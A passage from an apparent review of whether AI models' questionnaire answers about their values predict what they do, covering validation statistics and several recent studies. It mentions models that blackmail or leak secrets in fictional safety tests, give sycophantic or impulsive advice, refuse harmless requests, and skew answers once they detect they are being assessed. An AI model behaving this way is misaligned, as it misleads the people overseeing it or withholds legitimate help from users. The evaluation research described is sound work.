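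*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests that score how safely AI agents behave, illustrates the value of writing predictions down in advance. Among the first 21 models tested, the more knowledgeable ones were more prone to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe conduct. Before adding a last batch of models, Wang, Han and colleagues predicted that the correlation across all the models would fall between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its margin of error would exclude −0.44. The correlation was −0.16, but the margin of error still included −0.44, so half of the prediction failed. Without the written prediction, they could easily have reported only the half that succeeded. They still call all their analyses exploratory, because nobody independently dated their notes and they planned each later stage after seeing the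 earlier results.

The behavior should occur in a new conversation and in a different format from the questionnaire. If the questionnaire is still in the conversation, the model can read its own answers and act to match them. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked models about their intentions and attitudes concerning a task, then gave them the task in either the same conversation or a separate one. For sycophancy, which here means giving in to other people's opinions, the correlation between answers and behavior was 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. For honesty about their own confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 in the same conversation to 0.53 in separate ones. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in both arrangements, but their sycophantic behavior in one was unrelated to their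 behavior in the other, so the questionnaire had changed the behavior it was meant to predict.

A correlation near zero may mean that the score predicts nothing, or that the experiment couldn't have detected a relationship. To tell these apart, the developer needs a positive control, which is a change that should affect the criterion if the criterion works. She could add "List any files you could not find" to the bookkeeping instructions. If disclosure rises from 70 to 95 percent, her task and scoring can detect a difference. If it stays at 70, her keyword search may be missing the admissions, and she should fix that before concluding that the questionnaire doesn't predict disclosure. In Zhou and Ackerman (2026), *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, telling models to try hard improved their writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. Offering them their favorite outcomes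 improved it in none, and the positive control makes that result informative. An explicit instruction is a strong influence, though, so a successful control doesn't show that the experiment could have detected a weak one.

### Three questions that need different data

A study that finds that a score "predicts behavior" may have answered any of these questions:

- Does the score rank different models correctly? The developer compares the honesty scores of many models with how often each one discloses the missing file.
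- Does it rank the values of one model correctly? She checks whether a model that scores higher on honesty than on keeping users comfortable also puts honesty first when the two conflict at work.
- Does it track changes in one model? She varies the instructions or the randomness of the output, and checks whether disclosure rises when the honesty score rises.

The answers can differ. Suppose she tests three models with their ordinary instructions, and again after adding the line "Be professional."

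| Model | Honesty score, ordinary | Disclosure, ordinary | Honesty score, "professional" | Disclosure, "professional" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 50% | 3.4 | 45% |
| B | 3.6 | 65% | 4.0 | 60% |
| C | 4.2 | 80% | 4.6 | 75% |

The score ranks the three models in the correct order. But within each model, the added line raises the score and lowers disclosure, perhaps because a "professional" report is shorter. An operator who used the questionnaire to choose between the two sets of instructions would pick the worse one for every model. The table also doesn't show whether model C puts honesty above the user's comfort, since it might score 4.8 on comfort.

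*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) collects human cases of the same kind. People who respond faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, yet anyone who hurries makes more mistakes. Similarly, if people who worry about their health avoid coffee, heavy coffee drinkers might be less neurotic than other people even if coffee makes everyone who drinks it more neurotic. A correlation across people or models therefore doesn't show that the same correlation holds within any one of them.

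Studies of AI values have used all three designs. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compares models with one another. Zhou and Ackerman start from each model's own ranking of outcomes. The correlations from Kocielnik and colleagues describe changes within a model, across 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions for each of 11 models. Because those 594 observations come from only 11 models, they provide little help in choosing which model to buy.

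Even the ranking of models may depend on which behavior is tested. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models on four safety benchmarks, each run with four kinds of software around the model. About 59 percent of the random variation came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. Estimates of how reliably an overall safety score would rank the models ranged from 0 to 0.58, depending on the data included, and the margin of error always included zero. Six models are too few to show that an overall ranking is worthless, but a researcher who has tested a score against one kind of behavior shouldn't assume that it ranks models correctly on another.

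### What the score adds to simpler information

A score should predict better than a forecast that anyone could make without it. Some published scores fail this test. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, tests whether models can tell if records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline figure combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that flags every record without reading it scores 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models.

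For value scores, the obvious rivals are a model's general capability, its family (the developer and series it belongs to) and the behavior of the average model. Researchers usually measure the improvement with R², the share of the variation in the criterion that a forecast accounts for. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation. Incremental validity is then

*gain = R²(simpler information + score) − R²(simpler information)*

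Suppose capability correlates 0.60 with disclosing the missing file, the honesty score correlates 0.50 with it, and capability and the honesty score correlate 0.70 with each other. The honesty score looks useful alone, with an R² of 0.25. Capability alone gives 0.36. For both together, the standard formula for two predictors gives

*R² = (0.60² + 0.50² − 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.37*

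So the questionnaire adds 0.01. If its correlation with capability were 0.20 instead of 0.70, the same calculation would give 0.51, a gain of 0.15.

R² never falls when a researcher adds a predictor, even a useless one. In this example, with 25 models, a column of random numbers would add about 0.03 on average, more than the honesty score did. Adding model family inflates R² more, because family takes many categories. If the 25 models come from 17 developers, as they do in Contreras, the developers' names would account for about two thirds of the variation in random noise. It is safer to fit the forecast on some developers' models and test it on the others', or to check whether the higher-scoring of two models from the same developer is also the more forthcoming.

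When testing a measurement of how one model ranks its values, the natural baseline is the average ranking of all other models. Suppose the model's own measured ranking correctly predicts which value wins in 80 percent of its tasks, and the average ranking does so in 78 percent. Measuring this particular model has then improved prediction by only two percentage points, and nearly all the predictive success came from what models have in common.

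Wang and colleagues made such a comparison. They combined two knowledge tests into a measure of capability, removed the part of each safety score and each outcome that capability could account for, and correlated what was left. Capability correlated 0.60 with success at simulated customer-service tasks, and none of the three widely run safety benchmarks detectably improved on that prediction. But even with capability removed, one of them, AgentHarm, which scores whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, correlated 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Capability therefore doesn't explain that correlation, at least as far as knowledge tests measure capability. However, both measures count compliance with harmful requests, so the predicted outcome was close to what AgentHarm already measures.

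### Correcting for unreliable measurements

Noise in either measurement lowers the correlation between them. A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

*r_true = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)*

Here *r_xy* is the observed correlation, and *r_xx* and *r_yy* are the reliabilities of the score and the criterion. Suppose the honesty questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, but each model's disclosure rate, which the developer estimated from only a few jobs, has a reliability of 0.50. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.20 then gives 0.20 / √0.45, or about 0.30. With these reliabilities, even a perfect relation would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.67 on average.

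The corrected figure helps show whether honesty and disclosure are related at all, but it doesn't help a buyer who has only the noisy score, so a study should report both. The correction also depends heavily on the reliabilities. If the developer had put the criterion's reliability at 0.25 instead of 0.50, the same 0.20 would have been corrected to 0.42. Industrial psychologists have argued over this problem. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* reports that the studies behind a well-known set of corrected correlations gave reliabilities only sporadically, so the analysts used a general figure of 0.60 for job performance, which many of their colleagues doubted. When reliabilities are low, the formula is unstable even if the researcher measures them properly. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation in which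 the true correlation was 0.80 but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, which is impossible for a correlation.

### Why similar models give low correlations

Reliability depends on the group as well as the test. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the usual definition:

*reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)*

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and true variance comes from real differences between individuals. If the individuals become more alike while the noise stays the same, reliability falls. Suppose noise has a standard deviation of 5 points in both the honesty score and the disclosure rate, and the true correlation between them is 0.60.

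| True spread between models (standard deviation) | Reliability of each measure | Correlation a study would observe on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2.5 points | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The questionnaire and the meaning of honesty are the same in each row. The actual fall may be steeper, because other causes of disclosure, such as how carefully a model checks its files, may vary as much as before.

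*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes how psychologists can mistake a repeatable effect for a good measure of differences between people. In the Stroop task, people are slower to name the color of a word's ink when the word spells a different color. Laboratories almost always reproduce this effect, but because it is similar for everyone, the task is poorly suited to ranking people. Likewise, a test may find every time that all models prefer honesty to flattery and still give no usable ranking of the models.

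Studies of hiring face the related problem of range restriction, because employers can observe job performance only in the applicants they hired. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* notes that this makes a test look less valid than it is, and that the effect grows as the range narrows. A developer who compares only the leading models, all heavily trained to be honest, has the same problem. Adding older models would widen the range, but they also differ in capability, so the baseline would have to include capability. Taking more measurements is often better. In the last row of the table, averaging 16 independent measurements of each quantity would bring both reliabilities back to 0.80.

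### How little 25 models can show

Repeating a test doesn't add models, and the number of models limits what a comparison between them can establish. To find the 95 percent interval for a correlation, researchers convert it to *z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))*, add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and convert the two results back. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 between questionnaire scores and conduct has an interval from −0.11 to 0.62, so the questionnaire might be useless, or it might predict conduct better than most hiring tests predict job performance.

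| Number of models | Smallest correlation that reaches the 5% level | 95% interval around an observed 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.75 | −0.59 to 0.86 |
| 18 | 0.47 | −0.19 to 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.40 | −0.11 to 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.47 |

Correcting for unreliability doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the ends of the interval must be divided by the same number as the correlation. The developer's observed correlation of 0.20 rises to 0.30 when corrected, but with 25 models its interval would run from about −0.32 to 0.82.

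Wang and colleagues nearly made the first mistake listed in the table. Among seven models, those better at recognizing harmless records as harmless seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks (correlation −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with 18 models, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when they left out one developer at a time.

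The number of independent cases is usually smaller than the number of models, because models from one developer share training data and methods. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. It would need about 85 for a true correlation of 0.30, the top of the range that Mischel reported for personality questionnaires and behavior, and nearly 200 for one of 0.20. A null result from a small study is therefore weak evidence that a measure lacks predictive validity. Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more in their comparison with customer-service success, so their safety scores may have added something useful that they could not detect.

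### Agreement that comes from the method

Small samples can make the correlation too high or too low, but several common designs push it upward. The most obvious uses some questionnaire answers to predict others. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 13 statements about product recommendations on Amazon. The statements covered whether the recommendations were useful, whether they were easy to understand, and whether the respondent intended to buy, such as "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon." They reported as predictive validity the share of variance in purchase intention that the other answers explained (R²), which was 18.4 percent for GPT-3.5, 44.3 percent for GPT-4o and 59.9 percent for a human sample.

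Li and colleagues define predictive validity as how well one construct follows from the others. Their figures are correct by that definition, but they describe how the models' answers relate to one another, and no model bought anything. The procedure also made the answers depend on one another. To get varied responses, the researchers began each of 500 runs per model with a random question and a random answer, then had the model answer the remaining questions with all the earlier answers in view. If the random answer was an enthusiastic 7, a model that merely tried to sound consistent would rate both usefulness and purchase intention highly. A test of predictive validity would have given the model a budget and a choice of shops in a new conversation.

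Shared wording can also inflate the correlation, even when the two measurements come from separate conversations. If the questionnaire asks whether the model "discloses problems to clients" and the task instructions use the same phrase, both may trigger the same trained reply. Spearman's formula for correcting unreliability can't fix this, because it assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* confirms that related errors can enlarge a correlation, while unrelated errors always shrink it. Suppose that a habit of giving approved answers accounts for 30 percent of the variance in both the honesty score and the disclosure measure, and that nothing else connects them. They will correlate at 0.30, and correcting for unreliability will raise that figure further.

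An AI judge may have learned the same idea of a good assistant as the model it rates, so it may give higher scores to replies that match the model's description of itself. In Contreras, models' accounts of their own responsiveness correlated 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Adding more AI judges doesn't help if they share that bias. The developer should have people score a sample of the bookkeeping reports, or use a criterion that needs no judgment, such as whether the name of the missing file appears in the report.

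Running many tests makes a chance finding likely. If scores predict nothing, the chance that at least one of 28 independent tests reaches the 5 percent level is 76 percent. Zhou and Ackerman made 28 comparisons and corrected for all of them. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With 28 tests and 25 models, this raises the correlation needed from 0.40 to about 0.59, which few true relations between values and conduct would reach. A researcher who correlates ten values with ten behaviors runs a hundred tests and needs an even stronger correlation. She would do better to name the one or two correlations that matter before collecting data, and to treat any others she finds as predictions to test on a new set of models.

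## Do questionnaire answers predict what models do?

In most studies so far, questionnaire answers predict models' behavior poorly or not at all. They barely predict whether one model is more cautious or opinionated than another, and only slightly predict which value a model puts first when two conflict. But this evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because several studies use doubtful measures of behavior, and one of the most striking gaps between what models report and what they recommend could exist even if the questionnaire ranked the models perfectly.

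### Comparing one model with another

Contreras made the most direct comparison between models, and registered the plan before collecting any data. The questionnaire had 300 questions about habits that matter in a chatbot, such as agreeing with whatever the user thinks, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times, always in a new conversation. Contreras found five groups of questions on which the same models scored high: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. A model with a high guardedness score describes itself as cautious and inclined to refuse ambiguous requests.

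The questionnaire easily passed the usual consistency checks. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers within a group agree and has a maximum of 1, was at least 0.93 for every group, and the same five groups appeared in both halves of the data.

To observe behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user messages that invited the five tendencies without requiring them. Every model replied to each message five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. Three AI judges rated all of the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed about which models had more of each tendency.

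| Tendency | Self-ratings and people's ratings | Self-ratings and AI judges' ratings | People's and AI judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Even the top of that interval is below the 0.20 to 0.30 that Mischel reported for human personality tests. Noise in people's ratings explains little of this weak correlation. Their reliability, between 0.31 and 0.62, would have allowed correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, and four of the five correlations still lay between −0.18 and 0.26 after correction for unreliability. The results for single tendencies are much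 less certain. The interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47, so self-ratings might predict boldness as well as a decent personality test predicts human behavior.

The failure is clearest for guardedness, because people and AI judges agreed most about that trait. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers rated it slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. The answers would not have helped a firm choose a model that seldom refuses harmless requests.

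Verbosity is the partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71 percent of the maximum that measurement noise would allow, although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.70, includes zero. Self-rated verbosity correlated only 0.12 with the number of words in models' replies, but 0.35 with how often they offered unrequested further help. Contreras suggests that training pushes models more strongly to describe themselves as careful than as brief, which would leave their answers about verbosity more informative, but this is a guess. The verbosity group is also the least stable of the five, and the set of questions that belonged to it changed considerably when Contreras left out OpenAI's four models.

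On responsiveness, AI judges agreed with the models' self-ratings much better than people did. The correlation between self-ratings and judges' ratings rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so the agreement doesn't seem to come from judges rewarding long or neatly formatted replies from models that also describe themselves as helpful. However, the evidence that the judges differ from people is thin. The difference barely reached significance at the 5 percent level in a single test (p = 0.042), and a single factor behind all three sets of ratings could still have produced the pattern.

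A questionnaire about general habits may fail to predict what a model does because a user's message calls for something more specific. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questionnaire statements to the test situations much more closely. They rewrote 155 statements from established questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as policies for giving advice. One became a recommendation that people who are upset with someone try to see things from that person's side. A language model then turned each statement into 16 short dilemmas, each with one action that follows the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and ten others said which action they preferred.

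The researchers gave the remaining 2,262 dilemmas to 25 models, which answered in their own words but had to commit to one action. An AI judge decided which action each reply recommended, and it matched the researchers' reading in all 100 replies they checked. The models also rated their agreement with the rewritten statements, so every dilemma tested something the model had been asked about directly.

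All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of a seven-point scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland was ending in five minutes, and the user had checked neither their savings nor their work schedule. Grok 4 told the user to book at once, while all ten people preferred to wait.

A difference in average level doesn't show that the self-ratings failed to predict the models' advice. A self-rating of 3 out of 7 and a rate of 55 percent are in different units, and nothing determines which rate a rating of 3 should predict. Suppose three models rate their impulsiveness at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and recommend the impulsive action in 55, 60 and 65 percent of dilemmas. All three rate themselves as cautious and recommend the impulsive action more often than not, yet the correlation between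 their ratings and their advice is 1. The rate of impulsive advice also depends on which dilemmas are used. For this comparison the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, so people who think of themselves as cautious must often have chosen the impulsive action too.

How self-ratings rank the models is better evidence of whether they predict behavior. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that self-ratings often failed to predict which models would display more of a trait, and that the relationship weakened further when they included dilemmas on which people agreed. They also tested whether each model followed the statements it endorsed strongly more often than those it endorsed weakly. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits the relationship was reversed. They interpret the reversals as a sign that no relationship exists, since a stable reversal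 would still be useful for prediction.

The ranking may be weak partly because the models are similar. When people were evenly divided on a dilemma, ten models from different families agreed at least 83 percent of the time on average. But this similarity doesn't explain the more damaging result, that a model's stronger endorsements don't predict its own advice.

### Which value a model puts first

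A questionnaire that can't rank models might still show which values a model ranks highest. Song and colleagues tested this with eight models that anyone can download, because they needed the probabilities the models assign to text. They used a collection of 104 real requests from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. In the research behind that collection, 681 people had completed questionnaires and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. If people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with a reply, the reply counted as expressing benevolence.

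A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so multiplying the probabilities of the words in a reply gives the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. Song and colleagues averaged the logarithms of these reply probabilities over the replies that express each value. For each model, they ranked the ten values by this average and compared the ranking with the one from its questionnaire answers. They did the same for the Big Five personality traits. The table gives the average rank correlations, which use only the order of the scores.

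| Comparison | Ten values | Five personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

In all eight models, the two values questionnaires agreed more closely with each other than either did with the replies. In every model, power also ranked higher in the replies than on the long questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower.

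The results for individual models are very uncertain, because ten values can easily fall in roughly the right order by luck. The correlation between two random orders of *n* items has a standard deviation of *1/√(n − 1)*, which is 0.33 for ten values and 0.50 for five traits. The long questionnaire and the replies correlated at 0.72 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model and at −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model, and chance could produce much of that difference. The average over eight models is less uncertain, but the models are not eight independent cases because they were trained on much the same text.

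The human data suggest that the questionnaires and the replies are related, though the link is weak in people too. Song and colleagues found that people identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles, and this held for people whose data hadn't helped decide which replies express which values. The relationship is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001), but with this many people even a small effect would pass such a test. Grouping the replies by value explained about 8 percent of the differences in people's average ratings, compared with 2 percent expected by chance.

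In the models, the grouping explained no more than chance. A model that gave a high probability to one benevolent reply was no more likely to favor other benevolent replies. The models may have no steady disposition toward benevolence, or the reply score may be mostly noise, in which case even a perfect questionnaire couldn't predict it. Song and colleagues prefer the first explanation, which gets some support from the human data, but they have no second set of replies to test the score's reliability.

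The replies also came from a fixed list, and the models only assigned probabilities to them. The listed replies were at least plausible. When the researchers mixed the five with ten that the model had written itself, the most probable listed reply typically came fourth out of fifteen. Longer replies have lower probabilities, because each extra word multiplies the reply's probability by a number below one, but adjusting for length didn't remove the gap between questionnaire answers and replies.

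Another way to learn which values a model prioritizes is to have it choose between actions. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models and 47 people completed the 40-item values questionnaire and also chose among four actions at a time. The models' average questionnaire scores correlated 0.32 with how often they chose each value's action, compared with 0.41 for the people.

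Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing that people and models share. With only ten values, though, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.39 to 0.79 for the models' figure of 0.32, so its difference from 0.41 isn't statistically significant. Both figures also describe averages, so they don't show whether a person who rates tradition higher than other people do also chooses it more often.

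The study's most useful result is that the models' choices hardly differed. The pattern of choices correlated between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, and the models' average pattern correlated 0.99 with that of people. One could therefore forecast which values a model will favor in these dilemmas from any other model's choices, or from people's, and no questionnaire could have added much to that forecast. The similarity also means that the study can't test whether questionnaires rank models correctly.

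The dilemmas themselves may have produced this uniformity. In one, a parent is upset that the other parent plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new partner. The options are to insist on being consulted, to propose a meeting about their earlier agreement, to focus on how much the child will enjoy the bouncy castle, or to remind the other parent of family traditions. This is a strong situation, one in which an adviser's values make little difference, because most people would probably recommend the meeting.

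Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used a wider range of settings, combining 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, religion and health. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in each setting. Separately, the models chose between two prepared actions, one that expressed the value and one that rejected it. For work in India, for example, one model disagreed with the value "social power" but chose the action of making decisions for the team and enforcing its deadlines.

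Shen and colleagues describe the misalignment as substantial. Their main measure is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. If *d* is the number of cases in which a model disagreed with the value and also rejected it in action, and *m* is the number of mismatches, then

*F1 = 2d / (2d + m)*

The scores averaged 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These look low partly because the formula excludes the many cases in which a model agreed with a value and acted on it. Mismatches made up only 14 to 19 percent of all 7,392 cases. Some of them may come from badly written actions, since annotators from the relevant cultures judged only 88 percent of a sample of the actions correct.

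A mismatch rate of 15 percent needs a baseline, such as the error rate of a forecaster who ignores the stated values and always predicts that the model will choose the action expressing the value. This forecaster is wrong whenever the model rejects the value in action. For GPT-4o mini, the 1,144 mismatches and the score of 0.56 imply that *d*, the number of cases in which the model rejected the value in both tasks, was about 740. In another 415 cases, it agreed with the value but rejected it in action. The forecaster would therefore be wrong in about 1,155 cases, or 16 percent, which is hardly worse than the 15 percent error rate from using the stated values. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the error rate is about 3 percent for the forecaster and 19 percent for the stated values. The stated values did not reduce the error by more than about three percentage points for any of the seven models. These figures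 are approximate because the published scores are averages over countries, but they show that nearly all of the apparent agreement comes from models favoring most values in both tasks.

Researchers have also compared questionnaires with behavior in other areas. *The Personality Illusion*, by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, compares personality scores with behavioral tasks and reports that the two match poorly. Jung and colleagues compare tests of sexism, racism and morality with performance on practical tasks. Song and colleagues review these and five similar studies, and object that the behavioral measures often lack independent evidence connecting them to the trait, or closely resemble another questionnaire. A poor match in such a study may therefore result from a flaw in either the questionnaire or the behavioral measure.

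### Recognizable questions and approved answers

Song and colleagues think the wording of questionnaires explains why models answer them so consistently, even if the answers predict so little. The statement "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" almost names the trait it measures, agreeableness. In their collection of replies, one that expresses agreeableness is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and nothing in its wording points to the trait. A model that recognizes which trait a question measures can give matching answers to all the questions about that trait, even if it has no such disposition.

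They first checked whether models can recognize the traits. Each model read a statement and the definition of a value or trait, then said whether the statement measured it. The average F1 score, which combines the share of true matches a model found with the share of its claimed matches that were right, was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires but 0.09 for the replies to real requests. Larger models did better on the questionnaires but no better on the replies.

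To test whether recognizing the traits makes the answers consistent, the researchers also rewrote all 84 statements in the two long questionnaires to make the traits less obvious. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the share of the variation in answers that the traits explained fell from 49 to 24 percent, and it fell in all eight models. On the values questionnaire, it fell from 53 to 43 percent, but only five of the eight models showed a drop, which could be chance. Answers to the disguised statements also agreed somewhat better with the reply scores. Obvious wording therefore accounts for a good part of the consistency on the personality questionnaire and perhaps some of it on the values questionnaire.

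The third test compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a program for continuing text into an assistant. Tuning raised the share of variation that the values explained from 42 to 61 percent on the original values questionnaire, but left it at 45 percent on the rewritten version. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the idea that tuning teaches models to respond to value words.

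Tuning also raised the questionnaire scores for socially approved values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the matching reply scores rose in seven and fell in five. The replies changed in similar ways across the four models, but not consistently in the same direction as the questionnaire scores. This resembles Gulliksen's example of a pupil whose coaching raises the test score without improving the schoolwork.

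Socially desirable responding is the tendency to give answers that others approve of. Salecha and colleagues (2024), cited by Contreras, found that models' personality scores moved toward the approved end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more questions in one conversation, apparently because they detected that they were being assessed. The shift was larger in more capable models. Contreras asked each question in a new conversation, which removes the cue from earlier questions. The self-ratings still failed to predict behavior, so this effect can't be the whole explanation, although a model may recognize even a single question as part of a test.

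A questionnaire can still be useful when its wording reveals which value it measures. People can see that a question about a forgiving nature concerns forgiveness, and human questionnaires still predict some behavior. Models can sometimes recognize values in more realistic tasks too. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to pick the action in a dilemma that best expressed it, the models were right 89 percent of the time. Yet their questionnaire answers were a poor guide to their own choices in the dilemmas. A model that recognizes the value in a question could answer consistently without having that value, but only the failed predictions suggest that this happens.

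### Changes within one model

A developer who has already chosen a model may want to know whether a change in its questionnaire answers predicts a change in its behavior. Song and colleagues examined this with demographic personas, which researchers use to make models stand in for survey respondents. They instructed seven models to answer as a man or a woman, a young or an old person, someone on the left or the right, and someone with or without a university education. They then compared the resulting shifts in values with the differences between these groups in the European Social Survey.

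On the 40-item questionnaire, the models' values shifted in the same direction as the human differences in 62 of 80 comparisons. In the reply scores, they did so in 40 of 80, as expected by chance. The questionnaire alone would have made the persona aged 20 to 39 look convincing, because its shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the human pattern (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For the reply scores, the similarity was −0.26.

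The comparison somewhat favors the questionnaire answers, because the human differences also come from a questionnaire. Nobody measured whether young and old people would reply differently to these requests. The results show that a persona can change a model's questionnaire answers in a realistic way without changing its replies in the same way, but not that the replies are unlike those of the people the persona represents.

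A change in behavior may also depend on several attitudes at once. *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict* (Chen, Yu and Hu, 2026) considers decisions to share personal data for public health. Any decision by someone who cares about both privacy and helping others will contradict one of these concerns, so it can't be judged against a single value. In people, concern for privacy goes with less willingness to share, and concern for others goes with more. The study therefore estimates both effects together and checks whether each has the expected direction. Someone studying the missing ledger could do the same with a model's scores for honesty and for keeping the client comfortable.

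Ten models each completed three questionnaires 100 times, on privacy, helping others and willingness to share data. Because answers varied between runs, the study could test whether a model was less willing to share data in runs where it expressed more concern for privacy. The study's score is the average of *−log q* over six such effects, where *q* is the estimated probability that an effect runs in the same direction as in humans. A score of 0 means certainty that all six directions match, and higher scores are worse.

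GPT-4o scored 0.11, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 90 percent. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 scored about 0.23, or 80 percent. Mistral scored 2.27 and Qwen 3 scored 4.91, which correspond to 10 percent and less than 1 percent. The researchers couldn't estimate the effects from the answers GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 gave. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, at 0.86, as weakly aligned. But someone with no idea of the directions would assign each a probability of 50 percent and score 0.69, so the evidence for these two models leans slightly against the human pattern.

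The order of the questionnaires also made a large difference. When the questions about sharing data came first, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.11 to 1.09 or 1.55, depending on the order of the other two. In the main experiment, each model saw a summary of its earlier average answers before it answered the questions about sharing, so it could make its willingness to share match the attitudes it had already expressed. Similarly, Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' answers predicted their sycophancy only when those answers remained in the same conversation.

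The study measured action with another questionnaire, about whether the respondent would accept a loss of privacy, and no model handled anyone's data. The study therefore shows that some models' answers on related topics fit together as people's do. To find out whether the attitudes predict conduct, a researcher would have to put each model in charge of a set of records in a separate conversation and see which requests for data it grants.

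### Are human questionnaires the wrong tool?

Defenders of value measurement can reply that these failures are unsurprising because psychologists designed the questionnaires for people, who have childhoods, bodies and social lives. A model's behavior may vary on different traits, such as how readily it refuses or how much it hedges. If so, Big Five scores predict poorly because the Big Five doesn't fit models, and a questionnaire about the right traits might predict their behavior.

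This is partly correct. The report on "cognitive phantoms" had found that models' answers lack the structure of human answers. Contreras's five tendencies didn't reproduce the Big Five either, and no correlation between the two sets remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Song and colleagues' experiment with rewritten statements suggests that better wording can bring questionnaire answers somewhat closer to behavior.

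But Contreras designed the study to test this reply, and the results are strong evidence that human vocabulary isn't the main problem. The questions concerned behavior that chatbots really show, and the groups came from the models' own answers, yet the average correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09. Taubenfeld and colleagues started from human traits but rewrote every statement as a policy for giving advice. They then observed the models' advice on the same matter, and the answers predicted it poorly too.

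The criterion might still be at fault. Contreras used only 20 messages, four for each tendency. A model may be guarded about medical questions and relaxed about everything else, and four messages wouldn't reveal that. The average correlation between self-ratings and behavior on the four matching messages alone was 0.01, but it rests on too few ratings to mean much. A larger set of messages could reveal relationships that this one missed. But anyone who blames the messages would still have to explain why people and AI judges who read these same replies agreed fairly well with each other about the models and so poorly with the models' self-ratings.

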